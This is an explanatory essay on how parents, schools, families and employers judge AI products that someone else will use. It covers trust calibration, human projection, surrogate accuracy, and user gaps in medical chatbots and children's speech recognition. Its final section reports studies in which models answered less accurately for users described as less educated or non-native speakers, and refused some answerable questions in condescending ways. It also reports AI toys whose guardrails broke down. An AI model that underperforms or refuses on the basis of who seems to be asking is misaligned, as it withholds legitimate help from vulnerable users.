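# Calibrating trust in AI that one person chooses and another person uses

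## What does it mean to trust an AI on someone else's behalf?

Many AI products are chosen by one person and used by another. Parents buy talking toys for small children, school districts license tutoring software for pupils, adult children put companion robots and fall sensors in their parents' homes, and employers pick the assistant their staff will work with. The person choosing has to judge what the system can do, even though it is usually meant for someone else. Researchers call trust that matches a system's actual abilities "calibrated trust", and it is hard to develop without using the system oneself.

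Suppose a parent tries out a talking toy for five minutes, asking for a story, asking what whales eat, and perhaps testing a rude word. The parent is satisfied, and the child then talks to the toy alone for months. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) describes such toys as chatbots inside a stuffed animal or a friendly-looking robot, which companies often market as educational or as a way to cut screen time. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that when the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, the safety filters of two became less reliable as the conversations went on. Even a careful parent has little chance of catching a fault like that in a five-minute trial.

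The company that sells the finished toy is the vendor. It may build on a base model, a general AI model that can belong to another company, and add an interface, a personality and guardrails. Guardrails are instructions and filters meant to prevent harmful or unsuitable responses. In 2025, PIRG's testers reported that the guardrails they encountered varied in effectiveness and at times broke down entirely (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The parent is the proxy deployer, the person or organisation that picks an AI system for someone else to use; laws on AI define "deployer" in their own ways. The child is the user.

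### Calibration, and the feedback it needs

The usual vocabulary comes from research on people such as pilots, plant operators and drivers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow, since an operator can trust a controller but have no time to engage it. In this definition, the same person has the goals and bears the risk. With the toy, the parent wants the child to learn some new vocabulary and wants an hour of quiet, while the child wants someone to talk to and bears most of the risk.

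Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that falls short of them distrust, while Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, call it undertrust. Undertrust is the better word because distrust, in ordinary speech, can be justified. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. In a case of undertrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Haritz and colleagues add that in medicine, rejecting a safe and reliable system can itself do harm.

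*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates actual trustworthiness, which depends on what the system is like, from perceived trustworthiness, an impression people form, often from limited cues. A vendor can make a system seem more trustworthy without changing it, so more trust is not in itself an improvement.

Lee and See also describe two ways in which trust can be specific. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each part or mode of a system according to how well that part works. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes. If the toy's filters work less well in the fortieth minute of a conversation than in the fourth, a parent with good temporal specificity would trust it less by then. Choosing for someone else also requires trust that is specific to the user, which neither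 term quite covers. The same toy may work well for an articulate adult and badly for a four-year-old who mumbles, and the parent needs to judge how well it works for the four-year-old.

People calibrate their trust by finding out when they were wrong. Lee and See describe a loop in which an operator who trusts a controller uses it, sees how it behaves, and comes to trust it more or less. In laboratory simulations of process control, an equation in which a fault reduces trust most at first and then has a fading effect accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. The loop can break when an operator switches to manual control and so cannot see how an automatic pump controller would have performed. Lee and See offer this as one reason why trust does not fully recover after the automation improves.

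A proxy deployer is in roughly that operator's position from the day of the handover, except that the machine is still running. The child relies on the system and sees the results, while the parent learns only what the four-year-old mentions or what can be heard from the kitchen. So the parent's belief stays about where the first evidence left it, and that evidence tends to be about purpose. Lee and See point out that people new to a system have seen little of its performance but may well have a clear statement of what it is for. In one experiment they cite, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in it. Operators get past that stage by using the system, but a parent who has only the text on the box and five good minutes with it to go on may never do so.

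Users learn some of what they know about a system by word of mouth, which is not always accurate. People reasonably respond more slowly to a warning system that raises false alarms. Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this slowing.

When one person chooses an AI for another, undertrust is probably harder to correct than overtrust. A parent who trusts a toy too much may at least hear about it if an evening with the toy goes badly, but a care manager who turns down a good fall sensor gets no feedback because nobody is using it.

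### Where the error comes from

Suppose that performance means the share of a toy's answers that are both correct and suitable for a child. The proxy deployer has a belief about that share. The toy achieved some share in the trials that the proxy deployer saw, and it achieves some share with the user. The total error then splits into two parts:

belief − performance for the user = (belief − performance in the trials seen) + (performance in the trials seen − performance for the user)

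The left-hand bracket is the judgement error, which is how far the proxy deployer misread the trials they saw. The right-hand bracket is the user gap, which is how much better or worse the toy does in the trials than with the person it is for. Suppose a parent believes that 0.95 of the toy's answers are good, but the share was 0.90 in the five-minute trial and is 0.60 with the child. The total error is 0.35, the sum of a judgement error of 0.05 and a user gap of 0.30.

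The equation holds whatever the numbers are, because the performance in the trials is subtracted once and added once, and so cancels. Separating the two parts of the error is useful because they need different remedies. Telling this parent to look harder at the toy's answers, or to be less impressed by a fluent voice, could remove at most 0.05 of the error. The other 0.30 would remain even if the parent judged the trial perfectly, and only evidence about children, or about this child, would reduce it.

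Either part can be negative, and the two can offset each other. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | Belief | Trials seen | With the user | Judgement error | User gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent tries a toy, child uses it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Teacher tests a tutor with trick questions that pupils never ask | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
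| Suspicious buyer discounts a good demonstration | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |

The teacher has read the evidence correctly and still undertrusts the tutor. The suspicious buyer's trust is exactly right, but only by luck, because the same suspicion would produce an undertrust of 0.30 for a product that works equally well for everyone. A survey that only compared buyers' beliefs with users' results would record this buyer as well calibrated.

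For the arithmetic to work, all three quantities have to measure the same thing. A parent who thinks "it's good" may have had the stories in mind and never considered the safety of the answers. The result of a short trial also depends partly on luck. If the toy happened to answer ten questions well that it would usually get wrong, the equation includes that luck in the user gap, although the child has nothing to do with it.

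Neither part includes the outcome gap, which is the difference between the AI doing its task well and the user being better off. A tutor can give correct, clear answers every time to a pupil who copies them down and learns nothing. A sensor can detect every fall in a flat where nobody answers the alarm. The outcome gap does not belong in the sum because it is measured in other units, such as test scores or hours spent on the floor. A proxy deployer with a total error of zero can still be badly wrong about it, so whether the user is better off remains a separate question even if the product works for them.

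### Who is trusting whom

The equation covers one relation, the proxy deployer's trust in the AI. At least three others surround it, and they can fail independently.

The proxy deployer also trusts the vendor to describe the product honestly, protect recordings of a child's voice, repair faults, and make sure that updates don't make the toy worse. A parent may well think that the toy works beautifully but suspect the company of selling the recordings. Psychologists can measure trust in the vendor separately from trust in the product. Among the questionnaires that Everett and colleagues list, one has a subscale for developers' intentions, with the item "The developers are trustworthy", and another measures whether people feel assured because a reputable institution made the system. The same list shows how far the field assumes that the person judging an AI is also its user. Two of the scales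 include items on whether the AI will act in "my best interest", so a parent's answers would be about the parent's interests rather than the child's.

People may also apply a different standard when someone else is the user. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. The study they cite, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in 2016, concerned cars programmed to sacrifice their own passengers to save more pedestrians. Respondents approved of these cars for other people but were less keen to ride in them. This finding is more about who should bear a risk than about misjudging whether a machine works, so it is weak evidence that parents or managers are lax when choosing AI for others.

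The user's trust in the AI is a separate matter. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay warned that AI toys risk "engendering false trust and friendship" in young children (Michigan Public, 2025). A small child's trust is unlikely to resemble an estimate of how often the toy is wrong. In Everett and colleagues' terms, it would be more moral trust (is it good, and does it mean what it says?) than performance trust (does it work?). Lee and See (2004) cautioned that a conversational voice may lead people to attribute human characteristics to a machine and so expect the wrong things of it.

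The user also trusts the proxy deployer. A child tends to assume that a present from a parent is safe, and an employee may assume that someone in IT has checked the AI. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the training and regulation behind the role, even when they know nothing about the particular engineer. Students plausibly trust an AI their school gives them in the same way.

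This last relation can make the others circular. The child is at ease with the toy because it came from the parent, and the parent is at ease because the child seems happy with it. Each takes the other's calm as evidence, though neither has checked the toy. Lee and See call part of this meta trust, which is one person's trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. They described it as unexplored.

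### Tasks without a right answer

All of this assumes that there is a fact about how well the AI performs. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argue that for many decisions there is no such fact, or none that anybody could know. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog with a storm coming and asks an AI tool which way to go. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool deserved full trust about the length of the paths, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether the hiker decided well.

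Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions in the idea of calibration: someone can say which outputs are correct, the standard of judgement stays the same, and the goals and options are settled in advance. The second assumption can fail because an AI may change what its user believes or wants. They call problems that meet all three assumptions small-world problems, and those that don't large-world problems.

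They do not discuss companions or tutors, but their argument fits both well. There is no correct reply to a widow who tells a companion robot that she is lonely. If after a year she prefers the robot to the lunch club, it is doing very well by her new preferences, but her daughter, who bought it so that her mother would get out more, will think it has failed. A tutor's goal can be a good score on the next test or a liking for mathematics. Buying for someone else makes the difficulty worse, because two people's goals now matter and nobody may ever have compared them. Everett and colleagues make the related point that even if an AI taught and graded as well as human teachers, it would still be an open question whether pupils should have it instead of them.

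The objection rightly rules out any single number for how far to trust a companion, but it leaves room for narrower measures. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined, clearly scoped problems, and much of what a proxy deployer needs to know fits that description. Harmful responses can be counted. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, found more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children, according to Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*. "Unsuitable" is a judgment, but few parents will dispute that it covers telling a child where the kitchen knives are. False fall alarms can also be counted, and a test taken without the tutor can show whether a pupil has learned something. Distress is harder to measure because a small child or a user with dementia may not report it, though carers and teachers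 can watch for it. A proxy deployer can form an expectation about each of these, and that expectation can be too high or too low.

This reply carries a risk that Benk and Sokol identify in research on AI-assisted decisions. In many studies, researchers quietly turn a large-world problem into a small-world one so that their methods will apply. A school does the same when it buys a tutor to help pupils learn but rates it by the share of correct answers because those are easy to count.

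## How do people judge what an AI can do from a few trials?

People who try an AI on a few questions form beliefs about how it would answer others. A parent who hears an AI toy explain what whales eat, for example, forms some idea of how it would explain a grandfather's death. People have to generalize this way because nobody can test everything a general-purpose AI might face, but it is easy to generalize too far. A toy that answers one question in ten badly will still get through a ten-question trial without a bad answer about a third of the time.

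In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people use what they saw an AI do on one question to judge how it will do on another. They call the rule people follow the human generalisation function. They asked people online how likely a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how the model had handled a different question and asked for the estimate again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

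The second estimate was usually the same as the first. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom would hardly change anyone's view of the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore had to steer the survey towards pairs of questions that were likely to change people's minds. When people did change their estimates, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict many of them. BERT predicted an average chance of a change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so people seem to infer more from an AI's errors than from its successes.

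### How a better model can do worse

People go on to use an AI for whatever they believe it can do. In words, the formula that Vafa and colleagues give for its performance is:

performance in use = sum over all questions of (share of use that goes to the question) × (1 if the AI answers it correctly, 0 if not)

An ordinary benchmark fixes in advance the share of questions on each topic. When people choose what to ask, the shares depend on what they believe about the particular AI, so a more capable model can be right less often. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Someone who tries the weaker model sees its limits and uses it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. The same person sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do mathematics, and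 gives it single-variable calculus as well. If they use the stronger model equally for all three topics, it is right two times in three, while the weaker model is right every time, even though the weaker model isn't better on any question.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight models, scoring each on how well its answers matched the beliefs that people would form about it. For a person willing to use an AI whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a person who demanded 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first with 0.392. This reversal depends on a small margin from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the study used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, not the choices of people deciding what to delegate. All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking doesn't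 apply to current ones.

The argument applies to any AI whose abilities are uneven in ways people do not expect, and later work has focused on this unevenness. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a model with a high average score can still be hard to use well if people cannot work out where it fails. In a laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices far more accurately than they predicted an AI's.

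### Judging an AI as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI by what they know about people, which they call human projection. It starts from a sensible way to judge a human. In an invented example, a strong pupil solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 90% and 20%. The weak pupil is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. The strong pupil is three times as likely to solve a hard problem, but both usually solve easy ones, so a teacher learns almost nothing from a success on an easy problem.

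All this works because the same problems are hard for both pupils. The trouble starts when people carry the ordering over to a machine:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

When λ is 0, a person sees the AI's difficulties as they are. When λ is 1, the person assumes that whatever is hard for humans is hard for the AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring a problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for humans was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would fail it.

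The 911 participants who had to predict ChatGPT's results put its chances of success at around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They trusted it too much on the easy problems and too little on the hard ones. The drop they expected was about half as steep as the one a separate group of 222 people expected for a randomly chosen human. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute part of that difference to a belief that machines are better at mathematics.

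Next, participants learned how ChatGPT had done on one more problem, either very easy or very hard, and revised their earlier estimate for a different, hard problem. In the regression results, a success on a very hard problem raised that estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one. Neither inference was sound for this AI, because its failures were unrelated to how hard people find a problem.

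So the same habit produces both undertrust and overtrust. Buyers lose too much confidence in a tutor when it miscounts the letters in a word and gain too much when it writes a good sonnet. Which error a proxy deployer makes will depend partly on which tasks happen to come up in the trial, and a vendor who picks the examples has an incentive to show the sonnet. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that people tend to judge in binary terms whether a language model can do something, and that those whose first experiences expose its weaknesses later underestimate it.

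### Why people adopt everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out how projection affects someone who gets plenty of feedback. In their model, a firm has one task that is easy for humans and one that is hard. The firm knows how good its people are, but it learns about the AI only from the tasks it assigns to the AI. The firm projects fully (λ = 1).

Suppose the firm uses the AI only for the hard task, and the AI does better than the humans. Because the firm thinks of ability as a single quantity, it concludes that the AI must be better at the easy task too, and gives it both tasks. If the AI had done worse than the humans on the hard task, the firm would have judged it less able overall and stopped using it. Either way, the firm does not stay with partial adoption, even where that would be most profitable.

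Once the AI has both tasks, the firm may well see it do worse than expected on the easy one and better than expected on the hard one. The firm then settles on the single level of ability that best fits both results. If that level is above the humans', the AI keeps both tasks, including the one people do better. Using no AI is also stable, because a firm that never tries the AI, like the care manager who turned down the fall sensor, sees nothing to contradict its low opinion.

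In the experiment that followed, participants took 60 problems one at a time, gave each to a human or to an AI, and learned whether their pick had succeeded. Half were grade-school problems, on which humans succeeded 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, on which they succeeded 23% of the time. The AI's rate was 66% on both. Each participant then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. The rates imply these average scores:

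| Final choice | Easy problems (of 10) | Hard problems (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans do easy, AI does hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI does easy, humans do hard | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was called a "black box", and the instructions avoided any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which 55% of the Morgan group did, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

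The drop in full adoption is the better supported of these results. It also appeared in an earlier and larger sample, of 150 and 159 people, but that sample showed no rise in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems by school level the second time. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the data. The black-box wording also made people expect less of the AI from the start, though the effect on full adoption remained when the researchers allowed for this.

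Giving the AI everything lost about one correct answer in twenty, while refusing it altogether would have lost more than four in twenty. Undertrust was the worse mistake even though Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen the success rates to make over-adoption likely. Most people found the best split even with Morgan, but they had sixty rounds of immediate feedback, which a parent or a school buyer will hardly ever get. Experience does not always help either. Software developers have misjudged how much an AI they were using sped up their own work.

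### Silly mistakes and a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used Dewey, a working chatbot on the pregnancy and parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person might conceivably misread the question as one about installation, whereas hardly anyone would reply with baby food brands.

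Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents five real conversations with the chatbot Dewey. All the parents saw the same three useful answers first. In the last two conversations, 451 parents saw understandable errors and 454 saw baffling ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of error as equally useless. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after baffling errors than after understandable ones, and trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 49% of parents chose the chatbot after understandable errors and 39% after baffling ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, only about 15 and 6 people.

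Both groups of parents saw the chatbot Dewey give three useful answers out of five, so their beliefs differed because they misjudged it to different degrees. The parents who saw baffling errors probably trusted Dewey too little, since users rate a large majority of its answers as highly useful. Even the parents who saw understandable errors saw a worse run than Dewey normally produces. All the parents were judging a chatbot for their own use, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are harsher or more lenient when the chatbot is for somebody else.

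Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Someone who knows little about how an AI works needs a starting guess, and how well a person would do is a reasonable one. Learning about each task separately would lead to fewer wrong beliefs but could take much longer.

### What newer experiments add

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest challenge to the idea that mistakes on easy tasks put people off an AI more than mistakes on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool to win 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.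 Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

There was still some evidence of projection. Failures on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones, and an exploratory analysis suggested an effect on bids among people who rarely or never follow AI-related content. Differences in design may partly explain the contrast with the mathematics experiment. Anthis and colleagues gave participants ten results and a summary of the error rate before they bid, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants revised their beliefs after a single result. People who see an overall error rate may have less reason to draw conclusions from one odd failure.

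In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with a simulated AI assistant on unrelated tasks (grammar, travel planning and questions about images). The assistant's accuracy differed from task to task, but people carried some of their belief in it from one task to the next. When someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their opening belief for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, prescribes. A manager who likes how a chatbot polishes emails may well bring some of that confidence to an AI product for the warehouse, and a short pilot there will only partly correct it.

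Some findings in this literature apply only to particular models, such as ChatGPT 3.5's flat 82% and GPT-4's last place. A leading model of 2026 would get nearly all of those school problems right, so giving it every problem would be the correct choice and projection would do no harm. The findings about people do not depend on how good the model is. People take human difficulty as a guide, think in terms of one overall ability and revise their estimates too slowly, and a name and a typing effect make some of this worse. These habits could fade with experience, and Vafa and colleagues expected that the way people generalise might change. While they persist, projection causes harm wherever an AI's failures do not follow human difficulty. Better models probably make overtrust more likely, because a buyer who sees only impressive successes has no reason to lower their estimate.

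### Do people know the person they are choosing for?

Someone who chooses an AI for another person also needs to know that person. To predict from a trial how well a device will work for his mother, a son has to know what she will ask of it, how she will speak to it, and whether she wants it at all. The largest body of evidence on how well people know each other's wishes comes from medicine, where relatives decide about treatment for patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

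A systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients stated what they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them as surrogate or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median of 71%, though discussion did help in some of the studies it includes.

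Even 68% overstates how well surrogates can predict patients' wishes, because many of the choices are easy to guess. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients preferred a certain drug to no treatment, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. But they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

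*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates' predictions of what patients would want with those of a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule assumed that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the same, rather easy scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Years of living with someone did not make surrogates more accurate in these scenarios than a rule based on what people in general prefer.

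In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over about their partners' end-of-life wishes. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% answered correctly, yet more than 80% felt they knew those wishes rather well or very well. The confident respondents were right somewhat more often than the others.

Part of the problem may be that people consult their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people about a burdensome treatment that could save a life or leave the patient badly impaired. On average, participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they would themselves. These predictions may have been right, since couples may really agree and the study did not ask the partners. But participants also accepted the treatment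 for their partner at odds about five percentage points worse than they thought the partner would accept, so they chose something more protective than what they believed the partner wanted. A daughter may likewise be fairly sure that her mother would dislike a camera in the bedroom and install it anyway because she herself worries about falls.

There are good reasons not to apply the 68% figure to technology. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment needed to save or prolong a life, and the patients in them could not be asked what they wanted. A mother can usually try a sensor for a week and say what she thinks of it, so her children have less need to guess, though adult children still misjudge their mothers' views of such devices. The studies also cover only surrogates' predictions of what someone wants, and don't address whether a speech system will understand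 that person.

The standard for choosing on someone else's behalf is different when that person is a child. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that a surrogate for an adult is often supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, out of respect for the patient's earlier autonomy. A four-year-old has no earlier autonomy to respect, so a mother may correctly predict that her son will love a talking toy and still have good reason not to buy it.

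Feeling sure about someone is probably weak evidence of being right about them here too, and information about similar people can probably be as useful as knowing the person well. A son deciding on a fall sensor for his mother could learn at least as much from how other women of her age and health got on with it as from his own sense of what she is like.

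## Why can an AI work for the person who tests it and fail for the person who uses it?

A son can test an AI device, judge the trial correctly, know his mother well, and still be wrong about how well the device will work for her. This user gap arises partly because she will tell the AI different things than he did, in a different voice, for longer, and usually with nobody else in the room. She may also be better or worse than he is at noticing wrong answers.

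### Information that never reaches the AI

Some of the best measurements come from medicine, because doctors can agree beforehand on what a good answer would be. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home,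 which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

When researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

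Accuracy fell in stages. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the trial's data to estimate the loss at each stage.

| Where the answer came from | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model, given the doctors' full scenario | 95% | |
| Model, given one message in a layperson's words | 83% | 12 |
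| Model, in a whole conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 |
| Participant, after the conversation | 34% | 30 |

The split depends on the order in which one makes the changes, and Raman and colleagues caution that it may not hold for other cases. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Either way, both losses were large. If the AI's task is to name the right condition, the first 31 points in the table are a user gap. The other 30 were lost after the right condition had appeared on the screen, so they are part of the outcome gap.

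To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. In an example from The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), someone wrote about severe stomach pains without mentioning where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

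Small differences in wording mattered too. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Newer models still have this problem to some degree. In a side test of only 15 questions, *AusClinBench* (2026) found that ten models gave consistent answers to reworded clinical questions between 67% and 93% of the time.

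A proxy deployer could easily miss all this. A daughter checking a health chatbot for her father will probably type in a complete case, perhaps one whose answer she already knows, whereas her father will type "stomach hurts". In the trial, neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted well how real people would fare, so a more thorough version of the daughter's test might not help.

### Do newer models ask?

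The trial's models are out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Its participants were acting out illnesses they did not have, and people may describe their own pain differently. The closest newer evidence covers only whether the AI asks for what the user leaves out. According to The Star, OpenAI told reporters that it had retired the model used in the trial and that current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

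Asking users for more information does help. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, and their diagnoses were about 28% more accurate on average, based on participants who reported what a clinician had told them. The study scored the AI's diagnoses and not what people concluded from them, so it covers only the first of the two losses.

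By default, models from the summer of 2026 still tended to give advice before asking questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models four written cases, each with an opening that was either incomplete or vague and harmless-sounding. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None did after the researchers added a short instruction to ask first. In one case, the patient suspected food poisoning but had diabetes and had skipped insulin. No model's first reply asked about chronic illness or medication without the instruction, and one of the three did with it.

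Four cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that two products with the same base model can differ greatly in what they ask the user, because vendors write the instructions. A daughter who tests the chatbot with complete questions won't see that difference.

### Speech that the system cannot make out

Many products for small children and older people work by voice, but the person trying them out is usually a healthy adult who speaks clearly. The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

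*Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review of the field, includes a fairly favourable comparison. In one set of recordings, speech recognition had an error rate of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. If errors were independent and equally likely on every word, a six-word question would be transcribed correctly about 46% of the time for an adult and 30% for a child. A language model can often guess the meaning of a garbled sentence, so the practical difference may be smaller. In an older study of preschool classrooms, though, the best system had an error rate of 57.8%.

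Language matters as well. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) tested the Large version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on Arabic-speaking children and found an error rate of 82%, compared with published rates of 56% and 18% on two standard test sets. The children's recordings differ from those test sets in more than the speakers' age, so age can't explain the whole difference.

*Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) compared four speech models and found high error rates for younger children and for single-word utterances, which is how a shy four-year-old is likely to answer a toy. Sometimes the system does not respond at all. According to *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026), systems trained on adult speech often fail to recognize children's speech as speech, and speech impairments make this worse. In recordings of autistic children,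 *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found more errors when the autism was more severe. A parent listening from another room may think the child has lost interest in the toy when it keeps failing to respond to him.

These findings are about children, but they probably arise because the systems learned mostly from typical adult voices. That would plausibly also affect a man with slurred speech after a stroke, or a woman with dementia who stops halfway through a sentence. The children's figures don't show how large the effect would be for either of them, and a son who tests the device in his own voice learns even less about how well it will work for his parent.

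### Different answers for different people

A language model may answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy dropped most for users described as both. On science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's drops in accuracy for less educated users were not statistically significant.

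Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with under 4% when it was given no biography. It could answer some of these questions, since it answered them for other users. The researchers read the refusals to less educated users and judged about 44% of them condescending, patronising or mocking.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a possible explanation, though it is still a guess. In one stage of training, people rate a model's answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer an answer that confirms what they already believe. The model could then learn to give such answers to people who seem to know little.

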